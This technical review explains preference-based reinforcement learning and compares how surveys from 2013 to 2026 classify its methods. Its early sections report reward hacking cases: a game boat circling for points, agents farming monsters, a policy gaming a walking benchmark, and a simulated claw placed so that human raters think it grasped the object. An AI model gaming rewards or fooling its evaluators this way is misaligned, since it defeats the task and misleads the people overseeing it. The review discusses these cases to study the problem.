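# Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: How the Surveys Classify and Compare Methods That Learn Control from Expert Comparisons

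## Learning control from comparisons instead of a numeric reward

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns to control something, such as a robot, a game character or a course of medical treatment, from a person's judgments about which of two behaviours is better. These comparisons replace the formula that ordinary reinforcement learning needs to turn every moment of behaviour into a number. The person who makes them, called the expert, may be a specialist, a user of the machine or a paid labeller. Two groups introduced the idea independently in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) later put the scattered methods into one formal framework. Kaufmann and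 colleagues treat the newer term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" as wider than PbRL because it also covers corrections, numeric ratings and remarks in plain language.

### Reinforcement learning with a glass of water

*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) gives the example of a household robot arm that has to carry a glass of water from a kitchen counter to a table. The robot should keep the glass upright, avoid jerks and stay a safe distance from electronic devices.

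Reinforcement learning divides such a task into time steps. The *state* at each step consists of the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, the position and tilt of the glass, and the laptop's place on the counter. The arm takes an *action*, here a set of motor commands, and the state changes, partly by chance. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, either outright or by giving each action a probability. One run of the task produces a *trajectory*, the sequence $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_n)$ of states and actions. A *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory.

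In the ordinary version of the problem a designer also supplies a reward function $r(s,a)$, which scores each action in each state. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives its *return*,

$$R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The learning algorithm tries actions, observes the rewards and adjusts the policy so that the expected return goes up. The reward is all the algorithm has to go on, so whatever the designer cares about has to be in it.

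### Why the reward is hard to write

Suppose the designer awards 10 points for delivering the glass, subtracts 0.1 per time step to discourage dawdling, subtracts 5 for a spill, and ignores discounting. A hasty run that takes 20 steps and spills some water earns 10 − 2 − 5 = 3. A careful run that takes 80 steps and spills nothing earns 10 − 8 = 2, so the algorithm will learn to spill. Halving the time penalty to 0.05 reverses the ranking, with 4 for the hasty run and 6 for the careful one. Hardly anyone has a considered opinion on whether the time penalty should be 0.1 or 0.05, but most people could say at once which run they would prefer.

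Wirth and colleagues call this the problem of multi-objective trade-offs, one of the four main reasons they give for why rewards are hard to design. It gets worse as the number of objectives grows. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists several objectives for setting a table: arranging the cutlery, handling fragile plates carefully, working quickly, and keeping people nearby comfortable, for example by not pointing a knife at them.

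Reward hacking is the best known of the four. The agent earns a high reward without doing the intended task. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for seeing no dirt might cover the dirt up. Reward hacking has happened many times in practice. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, in which researchers used the in-game score as the reward. The trained boat never finished the race. It circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

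Reward shaping causes a different problem. A single reward at the end of the task ("the glass is on the table") specifies exactly what the designer wants, but an arm that starts by moving at random may never reach the table and so never receive a reward. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, which the agent may pursue instead of the goal. Dharna and colleagues note that winning the dungeon game NetHack is so rare that agents learn nothing from a reward for winning. Competitors in a 2021 challenge used the game score instead, and many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels, killing monsters indefinitely.

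*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) offers a partial cure. It traces well-known shaping failures to extra rewards that do not come from a "potential", a fixed number $\Phi(s)$ attached to each state. If the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, then (with $\gamma = 1$) an arm that returns to the state it started from, for example by moving towards the table and back, gains no extra reward overall. But the designer still has to think of a potential that guides the arm well.

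The remaining problem is how to score events that should never happen. Designers give such an event a finite negative reward because minus infinity breaks the standard algorithms. Every policy with any chance of the event would have an expected return of minus infinity, so the algorithm could not rank a policy with a tiny risk above one with a large risk. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a cancer treatment study whose designers scored the patient's death at −60. There is no medical reason to choose −60 over −50 or −600, but the choice may affect the resulting treatment policy.

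In practice, designers choose rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined published work on self-driving and found some form of this process in all eight publications whose authors explained how they had arrived at their reward. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, looked at the driving and changed the weights. Language models now do much of this writing and revising. In the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares, a model writes reward code, a policy trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. These rewards often beat hand-written ones on benchmarks, but a high benchmark score does not guarantee the intended behaviour. On simulated humanoid walking and crawling, 9 of 67 learned policies passed 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two human raters found all nine unnatural.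 A hand-scripted policy that hopped while facing backwards earned about as much. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm at one point with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

Comparisons deal with trade-offs fairly directly, since the expert only has to say which run is better overall. They can also ease the shaping problem, because an expert can prefer one failed run to another and so guide an arm that has not yet reached the table. They help less against reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues include a case in which people judged video clips of a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp an object, and the policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object so that it only looked like a grasp. Comparisons also take human time. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*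 (2025) says that learning a reward entirely from preferences may need a lot of data, and proposes using preferences to correct a hand-written reward instead.

### The decision process with preferences

Wirth and colleagues state the problem formally as a *Markov decision process with preferences*, a list of six items $(S, A, \mu, \delta, \gamma, \rho)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. For the arm the items are:

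- $S$ and $A$, the possible states and actions;
- $\mu$, the distribution of starting states (where the glass stands, how full it is);
- $\delta(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- $\gamma$, the discount factor;
- $\rho(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)$, the probability that the expert prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to trajectory $\tau_2$.

The only change from the ordinary problem is that $\rho$ replaces the reward function. It is a probability because experts make mistakes and may answer the same question differently on different days. The algorithm receives only a finite set of answers, not $\rho$ itself. Most methods assume that the expert always has a strict preference. Fürnkranz and colleagues don't make that assumption, so if one run is better on one criterion and worse on another, the expert may rank neither first and leave the two incomparable.

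What should a policy do with the answers? A policy $\pi$ gives each trajectory a probability,

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\tau) = \mu(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, \delta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

and a single answer $\tau_1 \succ \tau_2$ calls for a policy that makes $\Pr_\pi(\tau_1) - \Pr_\pi(\tau_2)$ as large as possible. Several answers can pull in different directions, so the general objective is a weighted sum of one loss per answer. Wirth and colleagues point out that one could give more weight to comparisons involving serious accidents, though every method they surveyed weighted all answers equally.

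Learning usually runs in a loop. The current policy produces trajectories, and the algorithm picks a pair and asks the expert to compare them, a request called a *query*. It then uses the answer to update the policy, either directly or through a learned preference model or utility function. The next section covers this distinction.

Preference-based reinforcement learning resembles three other settings. In learning from demonstrations, the expert performs the task and the algorithm imitates the performance or infers a reward from it. The expert must be able to steer the arm well, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that the learner then struggles to do better than the demonstrator. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) covers *dueling bandits*, in which the learner repeatedly picks two options from a fixed set and observes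 which one wins. There is no sequence of states, so no choice affects the situation in which the next one is made. In learning with advice, a numeric reward already defines the task, and the expert's hints only speed up the learning.

### Comparing actions, states or whole trajectories

The expert can compare different kinds of things, and the choice decides who does the hard part of the work.

In an *action* comparison, the expert judges which of two actions is better in the same state. For example, when the glass is near the laptop, slowing down is better than keeping up speed. If the expert judges actions by their long-term results, the algorithm only has to take the preferred action in each state and generalise to states the expert never saw. But the expert must then predict how the rest of the run would go after each action. Judging only the immediate effect is easier, but those comparisons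 are hard to use because they don't show whether a small gain in one state is worth a loss in another.

In a *state* comparison, the expert might say that an upright glass half a metre from the table is better than a tilted glass right above it. This again takes foresight, though somewhat less, because the expert need not weigh individual motor commands. The algorithm now needs a model of the transitions to determine which actions lead to the better states.

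Chess players have been making both kinds of judgment for decades. Fürnkranz and colleagues point to databases of annotated games, where marks such as "!" and "??" grade moves and other symbols grade positions. The two grades can differ, because an excellent move may only save a player from immediate defeat and still leave a poor position.

In a *trajectory* comparison, the expert watches two complete runs and says which was better. Wirth and colleagues consider this the least demanding kind of comparison for the expert, who sees outcomes and does not have to predict them. It is also the most widely used and the most general, because one can rewrite action and state comparisons as comparisons between very short trajectories. However, the algorithm must work out what in the preferred run led the expert to choose it.

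The expert's answer may also reflect how the runs started, for example if one began with a glass full to the brim and the other with a glass half empty. In 2017 Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle this. Later methods often compare short segments, which creates a similar problem. As Torne and colleagues note, two segments may come from different stages of the task, and it is not obvious how to rank a good reach for the glass against a clumsy set-down.

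### From answers to a utility function

Many methods turn the answers into a *utility function* $U$, a learned score meant to reproduce the expert's choices. The link between scores and choices is usually the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(U(\tau_1) - U(\tau_2))\big)}.$$

If two runs have equal utility, the expert prefers each with probability 50%. A utility gap of 1 raises the probability of preferring the better run to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 4 to 98%. Only differences matter, so adding 100 to every utility changes nothing. Doubling every utility widens the gaps, which describes an expert with the same ranking who makes fewer mistakes.

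To fit $U$, the algorithm looks for the scores that make the observed answers most probable. Writing $\tau_i^+$ for the preferred and $\tau_i^-$ for the rejected trajectory in answer $i$, this amounts to minimising

$$L(U) = -\sum_i \log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(U(\tau_i^+) - U(\tau_i^-))\big)}.$$

When the current scores for a pair differ by 2, the expert's answer adds only 0.13 to the loss if it agrees with the scores, but 2.13 if it disagrees, and the gradient on the scores is then about seven times as large. Contradictory answers do no harm in themselves. If an expert prefers the careful run to the hasty one in 7 out of 10 showings, the best-fitting gap is $\log(7/3)$, about 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% probability of preferring the careful run.

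If the expert prefers the careful run 10 times out of 10, a larger gap in utility always fits the answers better, so the estimated gap grows without limit unless the algorithm restrains it with a prior or by stopping early. Comparisons therefore don't fully remove the problem of the infinite penalty. If the expert always prefers the outcome in which the patient lives, the fitted utility function still gives death a finite score, which depends partly on the technical settings of the fit.

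The model also presupposes that one number per run is enough. That works only if no two runs are incomparable, and Torne and colleagues doubt that a single overall answer means much when one run is faster and the other safer. (Whether people judge clips by anything like summed reward is a further dispute, which a later section covers.)

### Credit assignment

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms need a score for each step, but the expert has judged the run as a whole. Methods usually assume that the utility of a run is the sum of the utilities of its steps, $U(\tau) = \sum_t U(s_t, a_t)$, and fit the step scores through the loss above. But the loss depends only on the sums. If a run of five steps should have a total utility of 3, the scores (3, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0, 3) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) fit equally well, yet they teach the arm different things: to grip well, to set the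 glass down well, or to carry on as before. Working out which steps caused the preference is called *credit assignment*. More comparisons reduce the ambiguity, since the same kind of step appears in both good and bad runs, but much of it remains after a few hundred answers.

In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) measured how much this lowers success rates. They fitted step scores to 500 comparisons on each of ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with a well-trained policy standing in for the expert. When they updated the policy using each step's own score, the arm succeeded in 67% or 63% of attempts, depending on the type of neural network. Using the total for the whole segment raised this to 78% with either network. With only 50 comparisons, the success rates were 40–44% with step scores and 51–52% with segment totals. Most of the decline with step scores came as segments grew from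 one step to about sixteen, as one would expect if ambiguity within segments were the cause.

Using segment totals gives every step in a segment the same weight, so it mostly avoids the question of which steps deserve credit. This suits the data in these experiments, which came from four policies of different skill, so each segment tended to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect it to do worse when a segment mixes good and bad actions, such as a smooth carry that ends in a spill.

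Step scores can also fail, however much data is available, because they assume that the expert's judgment depends only on what the recorded state contains. If the arm's sensors do not register how full the glass is, an expert who dislikes fast motion with a full glass but not with a half-empty one will seem inconsistent, and no score for "moving fast in this state" can be right in both cases.

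## How four surveys classify the methods

Methods that learn from comparisons differ in what they learn. Some score individual steps, some score whole runs, some predict which of two actions the expert would choose, and a few adjust the policy without scoring anything. Four surveys published between 2013 and 2025 classify these methods, and they don't all divide them the same way.

### Five approaches in 2013

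*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: A preliminary survey* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2013) covers five approaches and sorts them by how they get from comparisons of trajectories to a choice between policies. Comparing two trajectories does not directly rank two policies, because one policy can produce many different trajectories. A *value-based* method assigns numbers to policies, or to states and actions, and compares the numbers. A *relational* method directly defines when one policy is better than another, for example when its trajectories win more than half of their comparisons with the other policy's trajectories.

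Wirth and Fürnkranz point out that a relational rule like this can produce a cycle, even when the expert is consistent. For example, an expert might rank nine runs from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). Policy A produces runs 2, 4 and 9 equally often, policy B produces 1, 6 and 8, and policy C produces 3, 5 and 7. A beats B in five of the nine possible pairings, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five, so no policy is best. Comparing average numerical scores can't produce a cycle. If each run's rank is its score, all three policies average 5 and are tied. But this assumes that the step from rank 1 to 2 is as large an improvement as the step from 8 to 9, which the expert never said.

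### The 2017 scheme

Four years later, Wirth and colleagues classified 15 entries, some covering two papers by the same group. They compared them on six points: what the method learns, what the expert compares, how the method assigns credit, how it produces runs and queries, how it optimises the policy, and what it must know about the dynamics (how actions change the state).

The methods fall into three families according to what they learn. Two entries learn a policy directly. Wilson and colleagues (2012) keep a probability distribution over policies and update it with the expert's answers, while Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2013, 2014) rank a pool of candidate policies by asking about their runs. These were the two relational approaches of 2013.

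Two more methods, by Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) and Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013), learn a *preference model* that predicts which of two actions is better in a given state. They then choose an action by counting the predictions for all pairs as votes. The 2013 survey classified both as value-based because each prediction is a number between 0 and 1. But that number compares two actions and doesn't give either its own score, so a separate family makes more sense.

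The remaining eleven entries learn a utility function, which can rate runs that the expert has never seen. Busa-Fekete and colleagues' method instead needs fresh answers for every new pair of policies. But errors in a utility function carry over into the policy.

Wirth and colleagues then divide the utility functions by how they deal with credit assignment. A *value-based* utility (a narrower use of the term than in 2013) scores a state by how well things will go from there on. The policy picks the action with the best expected next state,

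$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \, \mathbb{E}\big[U(s') \mid s, a\big].$$

Here the expert has already done the credit assignment by judging the long-term prospects of each state. The method requires knowledge of which state each action leads to, which is available in board games. The two entries of this type cover chess (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2012, 2015) and Othello (Runarsson and Lucas, 2012, 2014). The scores are hard to reuse because they assume one particular way of playing the rest of the game.

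A *return-based* utility scores the run as a whole. It is usually a weighted sum $U(\tau) = \theta^\top \psi(\tau)$, where $\psi(\tau)$ lists features of the run and $\theta$ their weights. For the arm carrying the glass, the features might be the amount spilled, the time taken and the arm's smallest distance from the laptop. No sum of separate step scores can reproduce that smallest distance, so a return-based utility can express some preferences that step scores cannot. Jain and colleagues (2013, 2015), whose work is the source of the glass example, use this kind of utility, as do Gritsenko and Berenson (2014) and Kupcsik and colleagues (2015).

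A *reward-based* utility, now called a reward model, scores single steps. It works with standard reinforcement learning algorithms and transfers more easily, since a preference for keeping glasses upright still applies when the arm is heavier and responds differently. Zucker and colleagues (2010), Sugiyama and colleagues (2012), Akrour and colleagues (2014), Wirth and colleagues (2016) and Christiano and colleagues (2017) all learn one. An earlier method by Akrour and colleagues (2011, 2012) appears under both return-based and reward-based utilities.

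Producing runs and queries involves two unknowns, how the world responds to actions and what the expert likes. Most methods explore with a single strategy, usually some randomness in the policy, on the assumption that it will also produce runs that are informative about the expert's preferences. Akrour and colleagues use a separate criterion for each unknown. In two entries, the user can guide exploration, for instance by picking out states to compare.

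Queries follow one of three main patterns. *Exhaustive* methods ask about every pair of runs they need to compare. *Greedy* methods optimise fully against the current utility estimate before asking anything, which saves the expert's time but can waste many runs on a poor early estimate. *Interleaved* methods ask before optimisation is complete. Four entries instead learn from a fixed set of answers.

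Some methods obtain the policy by searching directly over its parameters, which typically works for policies with fewer than a hundred parameters. Others use reinforcement learning, plan with a model of the dynamics, or take the action with the best predicted outcome. Planning is sensitive to errors in the model, because the planner may find a route that works only in the model.

The table lists all 15 entries. A "parametric policy" is a policy described by a fixed-length list of numbers, and "any start" means that the method must be able to start a run from any state.

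| What is learned | Entry | Expert compares | Exploration; queries | Policy comes from | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2013, 2014) | trajectories | single; exhaustive | policy search | parametric policy |
| Policy | Wilson and colleagues (2012) | trajectories | single; interleaved | policy search | parametric policy; known dynamics or any start |
| Preference model | Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) | actions | none; exhaustive | best action | known dynamics or any start; discrete actions |
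| Preference model | Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013) | trajectories | single; exhaustive | best action | discrete states and actions |
| Utility (value) | Runarsson and Lucas (2012, 2014) | states | none | best action | known dynamics |
| Utility (value) | Wirth and Fürnkranz (2012, 2015) | states | none | best action | known dynamics |
| Utility (return) | Gritsenko and Berenson (2014) | trajectories | none | planning | known dynamics |
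| Utility (return) | Jain and colleagues (2013, 2015) | trajectories | single and user-guided; exhaustive | planning | known dynamics |
| Utility (return) | Kupcsik and colleagues (2015) | trajectories | single; exhaustive | policy search | parametric policy |
| Utility (return, reward) | Akrour and colleagues (2011, 2012) | trajectories | separate; interleaved | policy search | parametric policy |
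| Utility (reward) | Akrour and colleagues (2014) | trajectories | separate; greedy | reinforcement learning or policy search | stored samples or parametric policy |
| Utility (reward) | Christiano and colleagues (2017) | trajectories | single; interleaved | reinforcement learning | – |
| Utility (reward) | Sugiyama and colleagues (2012) | trajectories | none | best action | known dynamics; discrete states and actions |
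| Utility (reward) | Wirth and colleagues (2016) | trajectories | single; interleaved | reinforcement learning | – |
| Utility (reward) | Zucker and colleagues (2010) | states | single; user-guided | planning | known dynamics |

Six entries need known dynamics, and two more need either known dynamics or a free choice of starting state, which usually means a simulator. Only two entries have nothing in the last column. Both learn a reward-based utility from trajectory comparisons and optimise it with reinforcement learning, the combination most later work adopted.

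### Why nobody could say which method was best

The table describes the methods but doesn't rank them, and Wirth and colleagues concluded that a satisfactory comparison was not possible in 2017. Their overview of experiments has 16 rows of papers and 19 test domains, from pole balancing to chess, and half of the rows are marked for only one domain.

The methods needed very different numbers of comparisons. On classic small problems, typical methods of the time found an optimal policy with 5 to 40. Christiano and colleagues used several hundred for simulated robots and video games. The best chess results took 2.12 million, which Wirth and Fürnkranz derived from annotated games. Chess was a much harder problem and its comparisons already existed, so these counts alone are a poor measure of the methods' relative efficiency.

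Papers that named the same domain often ran different tests. Researchers added noise, removed the conditions that end a run, chose different state features or set different limits on the actions. Any of these changes can matter a lot. For example, an expert who never errs needs only one answer to identify the better of two runs, but if the expert is right only 70% of the time, it takes a majority vote over 15 answers to be right 95% of the time. Many algorithms also skipped part of the problem, such as deciding what to ask or generalising to new states, so similar scores could reflect quite different achievements.

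### Deep networks and guarantees

*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, written in 2022 and posted online in 2024) extends the 2017 framework. It keeps the formal definition and the three kinds of comparison, mentions preference models only briefly, and divides utility functions into linear and non-linear ones. It focuses mainly on non-linear utilities in the form of deep neural networks, starting with Christiano and colleagues' method. The quality of a linear utility is limited by its hand-chosen features, whereas a network can learn useful features itself, given enough comparisons.

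They also added a section on mathematical guarantees, which the 2017 survey lacked. One type bounds the *cumulative regret*, the total return that an algorithm loses against the best policy while it learns. Abdelkareem and colleagues credit Novoseller and colleagues (2020) with the first solid result of this type for PbRL, a bound that grows in proportion to

$$|S|\sqrt{2\,|A|\,N h \log |A|},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $h$ is the length of a run and $N$ the number of rounds of learning. Because $N$ is under the square root, four times as many rounds only double the bound on the total loss, so the bound on the average loss per round halves. The result is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens after enough rounds, and "enough" can grow exponentially with the length of a run.

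The other type of guarantee gives an amount of data sufficient to find a policy whose return is within $\epsilon$ of the best. Xu and colleagues (2020) proved that a number of comparisons on the order of $h|S|^2|A|/\epsilon^2$ is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a small grid world with 100 states, 4 actions, runs of 20 steps and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the formula gives 80 million comparisons. This is an upper bound with unknown constants, so the algorithm may need far fewer in practice, but the guarantee doesn't help anyone plan how many questions to ask a human. For a robot arm with continuous joint angles, $|S|$ is infinite and the formula doesn't apply. Abdelkareem and colleagues accordingly list more complex state spaces as future work.

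The review also describes B-Pref, the field's first shared benchmark, which uses simulated teachers designed to make mistakes. B-Pref was a direct response to the 2017 complaint.

One of the review's new categories is wrong, though. Abdelkareem and colleagues divide the deep methods into "online" and "offline", and file PEBBLE, a 2021 method by Lee and colleagues, under "offline" because it trains on stored experience. PEBBLE is actually *off-policy*. Kaufmann and colleagues give the usual definition of an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from steps that its current policy did not produce, typically by keeping old steps in a buffer. One of their examples is soft actor-critic, the algorithm inside PEBBLE. *Offline* learning is stricter and uses only a fixed dataset of past interactions, whereas PEBBLE keeps acting in its environment and collecting new answers from the expert.

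The difference matters in practice. If an offline learner wrongly rates a fast swing of the glass over the laptop as good, and the recorded data contain no such swing, nothing will correct the error before deployment. An off-policy learner like PEBBLE will try the swing, and the expert may then see it and object. The methods that the review calls "online" are *on-policy*: they train only on fresh experience. The review's division would therefore work if its labels were "on-policy" and "off-policy".

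### From preferences to human feedback

The first version of Kaufmann and colleagues' survey appeared in December 2023 and the journal version in July 2025. They describe it as the continuation of the 2017 survey and mainly cover work published since then, but they use different selection criteria. To be included, a method must learn a reward model from human feedback and have no other source of information about the goal. The learning must also be interactive, and the agent must be able to continue while it waits for answers. The journal version has a separate section on language models but covers control and robotics most thoroughly.

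With the reward model fixed as the thing to learn, the main question of 2017 largely disappears. Kaufmann and colleagues instead organise the field by the stages of a pipeline: what feedback people give, how the system collects it, how it trains the reward model, and how it trains the policy. They describe feedback by six attributes:

- how many runs the person judges at once;
- whether the person watches, acts or shares control;
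- whether the judgment concerns a step, a segment or a whole run;
- whether the person judges the behaviour itself or some feature of it;
- whether the person means to evaluate, instruct or describe, or is simply pursuing the goal;
- whether the feedback is explicit or a by-product of something else.

Comparing two clips of the arm gives explicit feedback on two segments, while hitting the emergency stop as the glass swings over the laptop gives implicit feedback on one run. The stop shows that something was wrong but not what would have been better, so Kaufmann and colleagues class it as a supplement that can't train a reward model by itself. They distinguish eleven classes of feedback, of which comparisons are one, and they treat the 2017 distinction between actions, states and trajectories as a difference in how much behaviour the person judges at once.

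Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish their survey from the 2017 survey by saying that the earlier one primarily covers methods that learn policies without deriving a reward model. On the most natural reading, the 2017 table does not support this, since 11 of its 15 entries learn a utility function, two learn a policy directly and two learn a preference model. The claim holds up better if a reward model has to score single steps. That excludes value-based and return-based utilities and leaves only five or six entries with a reward model, depending on how one classifies Akrour and colleagues' earlier method. Even so, Wirth and colleagues did not neglect reward models. They concluded that reward-based utilities seemed especially suitable where no good parametric policy was available, and the field went on to use them almost everywhere.

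Some of the disagreement is over terms. "Reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) came into use around 2021, at first with the same meaning as PbRL. Christiano and colleagues called their 2017 method preference-based, but researchers now often cite their paper as a founding work of RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues limit PbRL to relative judgments and treat RLHF as the wider term, though they acknowledge that this is their interpretation of how people use the terms. Jeon and colleagues (2020) distinguish the two by what the method learns and restrict PbRL to methods that learn a policy directly.

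Jeon and colleagues' definition would exclude most of the 2017 table, including nearly all the methods that now seem central. Sorting by feedback works better, although some methods are still hard to classify. Jain and colleagues let the user correct the robot's trajectory, and Kaufmann and colleagues classify corrections as outside PbRL. But Jain and colleagues' method treats the corrected trajectory as better than all the robot's own attempts, which turns the correction into a set of comparisons before learning starts.

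### What the 2017 survey left open

Wirth and colleagues ended with a list of open problems:

- Incomparable trajectories. No utility-based method could offer a range of policies with different trade-offs when the expert ranked neither run first.
- Exploring preferences and dynamics together, so that the same runs teach the algorithm about both.
- Flexible utilities from few labels. Neural networks needed many comparisons, and the more economical alternatives became too expensive to compute on large problems.
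- Mixing kinds of feedback, for example starting from demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons.
- Risk aversion. No method could limit how bad the worst case would be, such as a run that damages the robot.
- Comparing runs that begin in different states.
- Sample efficiency, which learning a model of the dynamics might improve.
- A common test for comparing algorithms.

Progress has been uneven. B-Pref addressed the last item, and Kaufmann and colleagues describe many systems that mix kinds of feedback. But Abdelkareem and colleagues' own list in 2022 still included incomparable trajectories, risk and starting states, with much the same suggested remedies as in 2017. *PB$^2$* (2025) proposes exploring the space of preferences with a population of policies.

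Incomparability remains a problem even when a method records incomparable runs as ties. *SENIOR* (2025), a method for choosing queries and guiding exploration, labels an incomparable pair (0.5, 0.5), as if each run had an even chance of winning. In the Bradley-Terry model, this label pulls the two utilities together. Suppose the expert can't rank a fast run that spills a little against a slow run that spills nothing. A third run is just like the slow one but two seconds quicker. The expert prefers it to the slow run but still can't rank it against the fast one. No utility function can fit all three labels, because the fast run would need the same utility as each of the others, while the third run would need a higher utility than the slow one.

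With one answer for each pair, the best fit places the fast run halfway between the other two. It predicts that the expert would choose the quicker clean run over the fast one 68% of the time, and the fast one over the slow one just as often. The model therefore produces a ranking that the expert declined to give. Kaufmann and colleagues note that some systems instead discard incomparable pairs. This avoids the contradiction but loses the information that there was a trade-off. Neither approach produces the range of policies that Wirth and colleagues wanted. Researchers are still working on this problem, and *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) considers the case of several objectives.

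### Reviews of 2025 and 2026

More recent reviews treat preferences as one part of a larger subject. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort reward models by where the reward comes from, whether it reflects the task or only encourages exploration, and whether the system learns it from demonstrations, goals or preferences. Language and vision models can now do the comparing, a source of reward that barely existed in 2017. The review also covers ways of checking a reward model without training a policy on it, such as measuring its distance from a known true reward. It suggests future work on rewards with several components instead of one number, which is essentially the 2017 survey's remedy for incomparability.

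W. Yu's *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (2026) also addresses how to compare results. Papers often report simulated runs, demonstrations and human comparisons alike as "samples", although simulated runs take no human time. The survey proposes that papers report three numbers separately: interactions with the environment, minutes of human time, and participants. Any research group could do this without waiting for the field to agree on a benchmark.

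The same survey raises a difficulty that is absent from the 2017 list. The standard problem definition separates the expert's preferences, $\rho$, from the dynamics, $\delta$. But when a robot hands a glass to the expert, the expert's grip and reactions are part of the dynamics, and they change as the expert gets used to the robot. If the expert's judgments become more favourable over a session, the reason may be that the expert has learned to take the glass rather than that the robot has learned to hand it over better.

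## A Bayesian search over policies, and later direct methods

Two of the 15 entries in the 2017 table learn a policy directly from comparisons, without first scoring runs or steps. The argument for this is that the expert judges behaviour and the learner has to get behaviour right, so an intermediate utility function adds another possible source of error. Both entries date from 2012 to 2014 and had few direct successors, but the idea returned in 2023 in a form that suits neural networks.

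### A probability for every policy

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli assume that the expert has a target policy in mind, even if the expert couldn't demonstrate it. Each query shows two short clips that start from the same state, and the expert picks the one that looks more like the target. A list of parameters $\theta$ describes each candidate policy, and the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over $\theta$. The distribution before any answers, called the *prior*, is a bell curve centred on zero, which favours policies with small parameters.

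To connect answers to policies, the method needs a distance between two clips. Wilson and colleagues add up the gaps between states and between actions at each step:

$$f(\tau, \tau') = \sum_t \big( \lVert s_t - s'_t \rVert + \lVert a_t - a'_t \rVert \big).$$

Let $d(\tau, \theta)$ be the average distance between clip $\tau$ and the clips that policy $\theta$ would produce from the same starting state. If $\theta$ is the expert's target, the probability of preferring $\tau_1$ is

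$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid \theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\tau_2, \theta) - d(\tau_1, \theta)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the one in the Bradley-Terry model, and $\sigma$ sets how often the expert errs. A policy therefore gains probability when its own runs lie closer to the preferred clip than to the rejected one. Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior by this likelihood for every answer and rescale the result so that it sums to one.

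Suppose there are only three candidates for carrying the glass, which move the arm 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 metres per step. Over four steps, the positions of the slow and medium policies differ by 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and their actions by 0.1 each time, so the distance between them is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The distance between slow and fast is 2. The expert sees a slow clip and a fast clip and prefers the slow one. With $\sigma = 1$, the update is:

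| Policy | Probability before | Distance to slow clip | Distance to fast clip | Likelihood of the answer | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 33.3% | 0 | 2 | $\Phi(2) = 0.977$ | 65.2% |
| Medium | 33.3% | 1 | 1 | $\Phi(0) = 0.5$ | 33.3% |
| Fast | 33.3% | 2 | 0 | $\Phi(-2) = 0.023$ | 1.5% |

If the expert then prefers a medium clip to a slow one, the probabilities become 26%, 71% and 3%. The fast policy stays near zero because the first answer still counts.

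Real policies have too many parameters for a table like this, so the algorithm draws samples from the updated distribution (the *posterior*) by Hybrid Monte Carlo. Hybrid Monte Carlo moves through the space of policies with random momentum and uses the gradient of the posterior to steer towards more probable ones. Each gradient requires simulated runs of the candidate policy, so the method needs a simulator that can start from any state. The algorithm then returns the most probable sampled policy.

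### Which pair of clips to show

Wilson and colleagues compared three ways of choosing queries. The simplest draws a random starting state and two policies from the prior, so earlier answers have no effect. *Query by disagreement* draws the two policies from the posterior instead, and uses them only if their clips are far enough apart. With $\sigma = 1$ the threshold is about 1.64, so the slow and fast clips above would qualify as a query, but the slow and medium clips would not.

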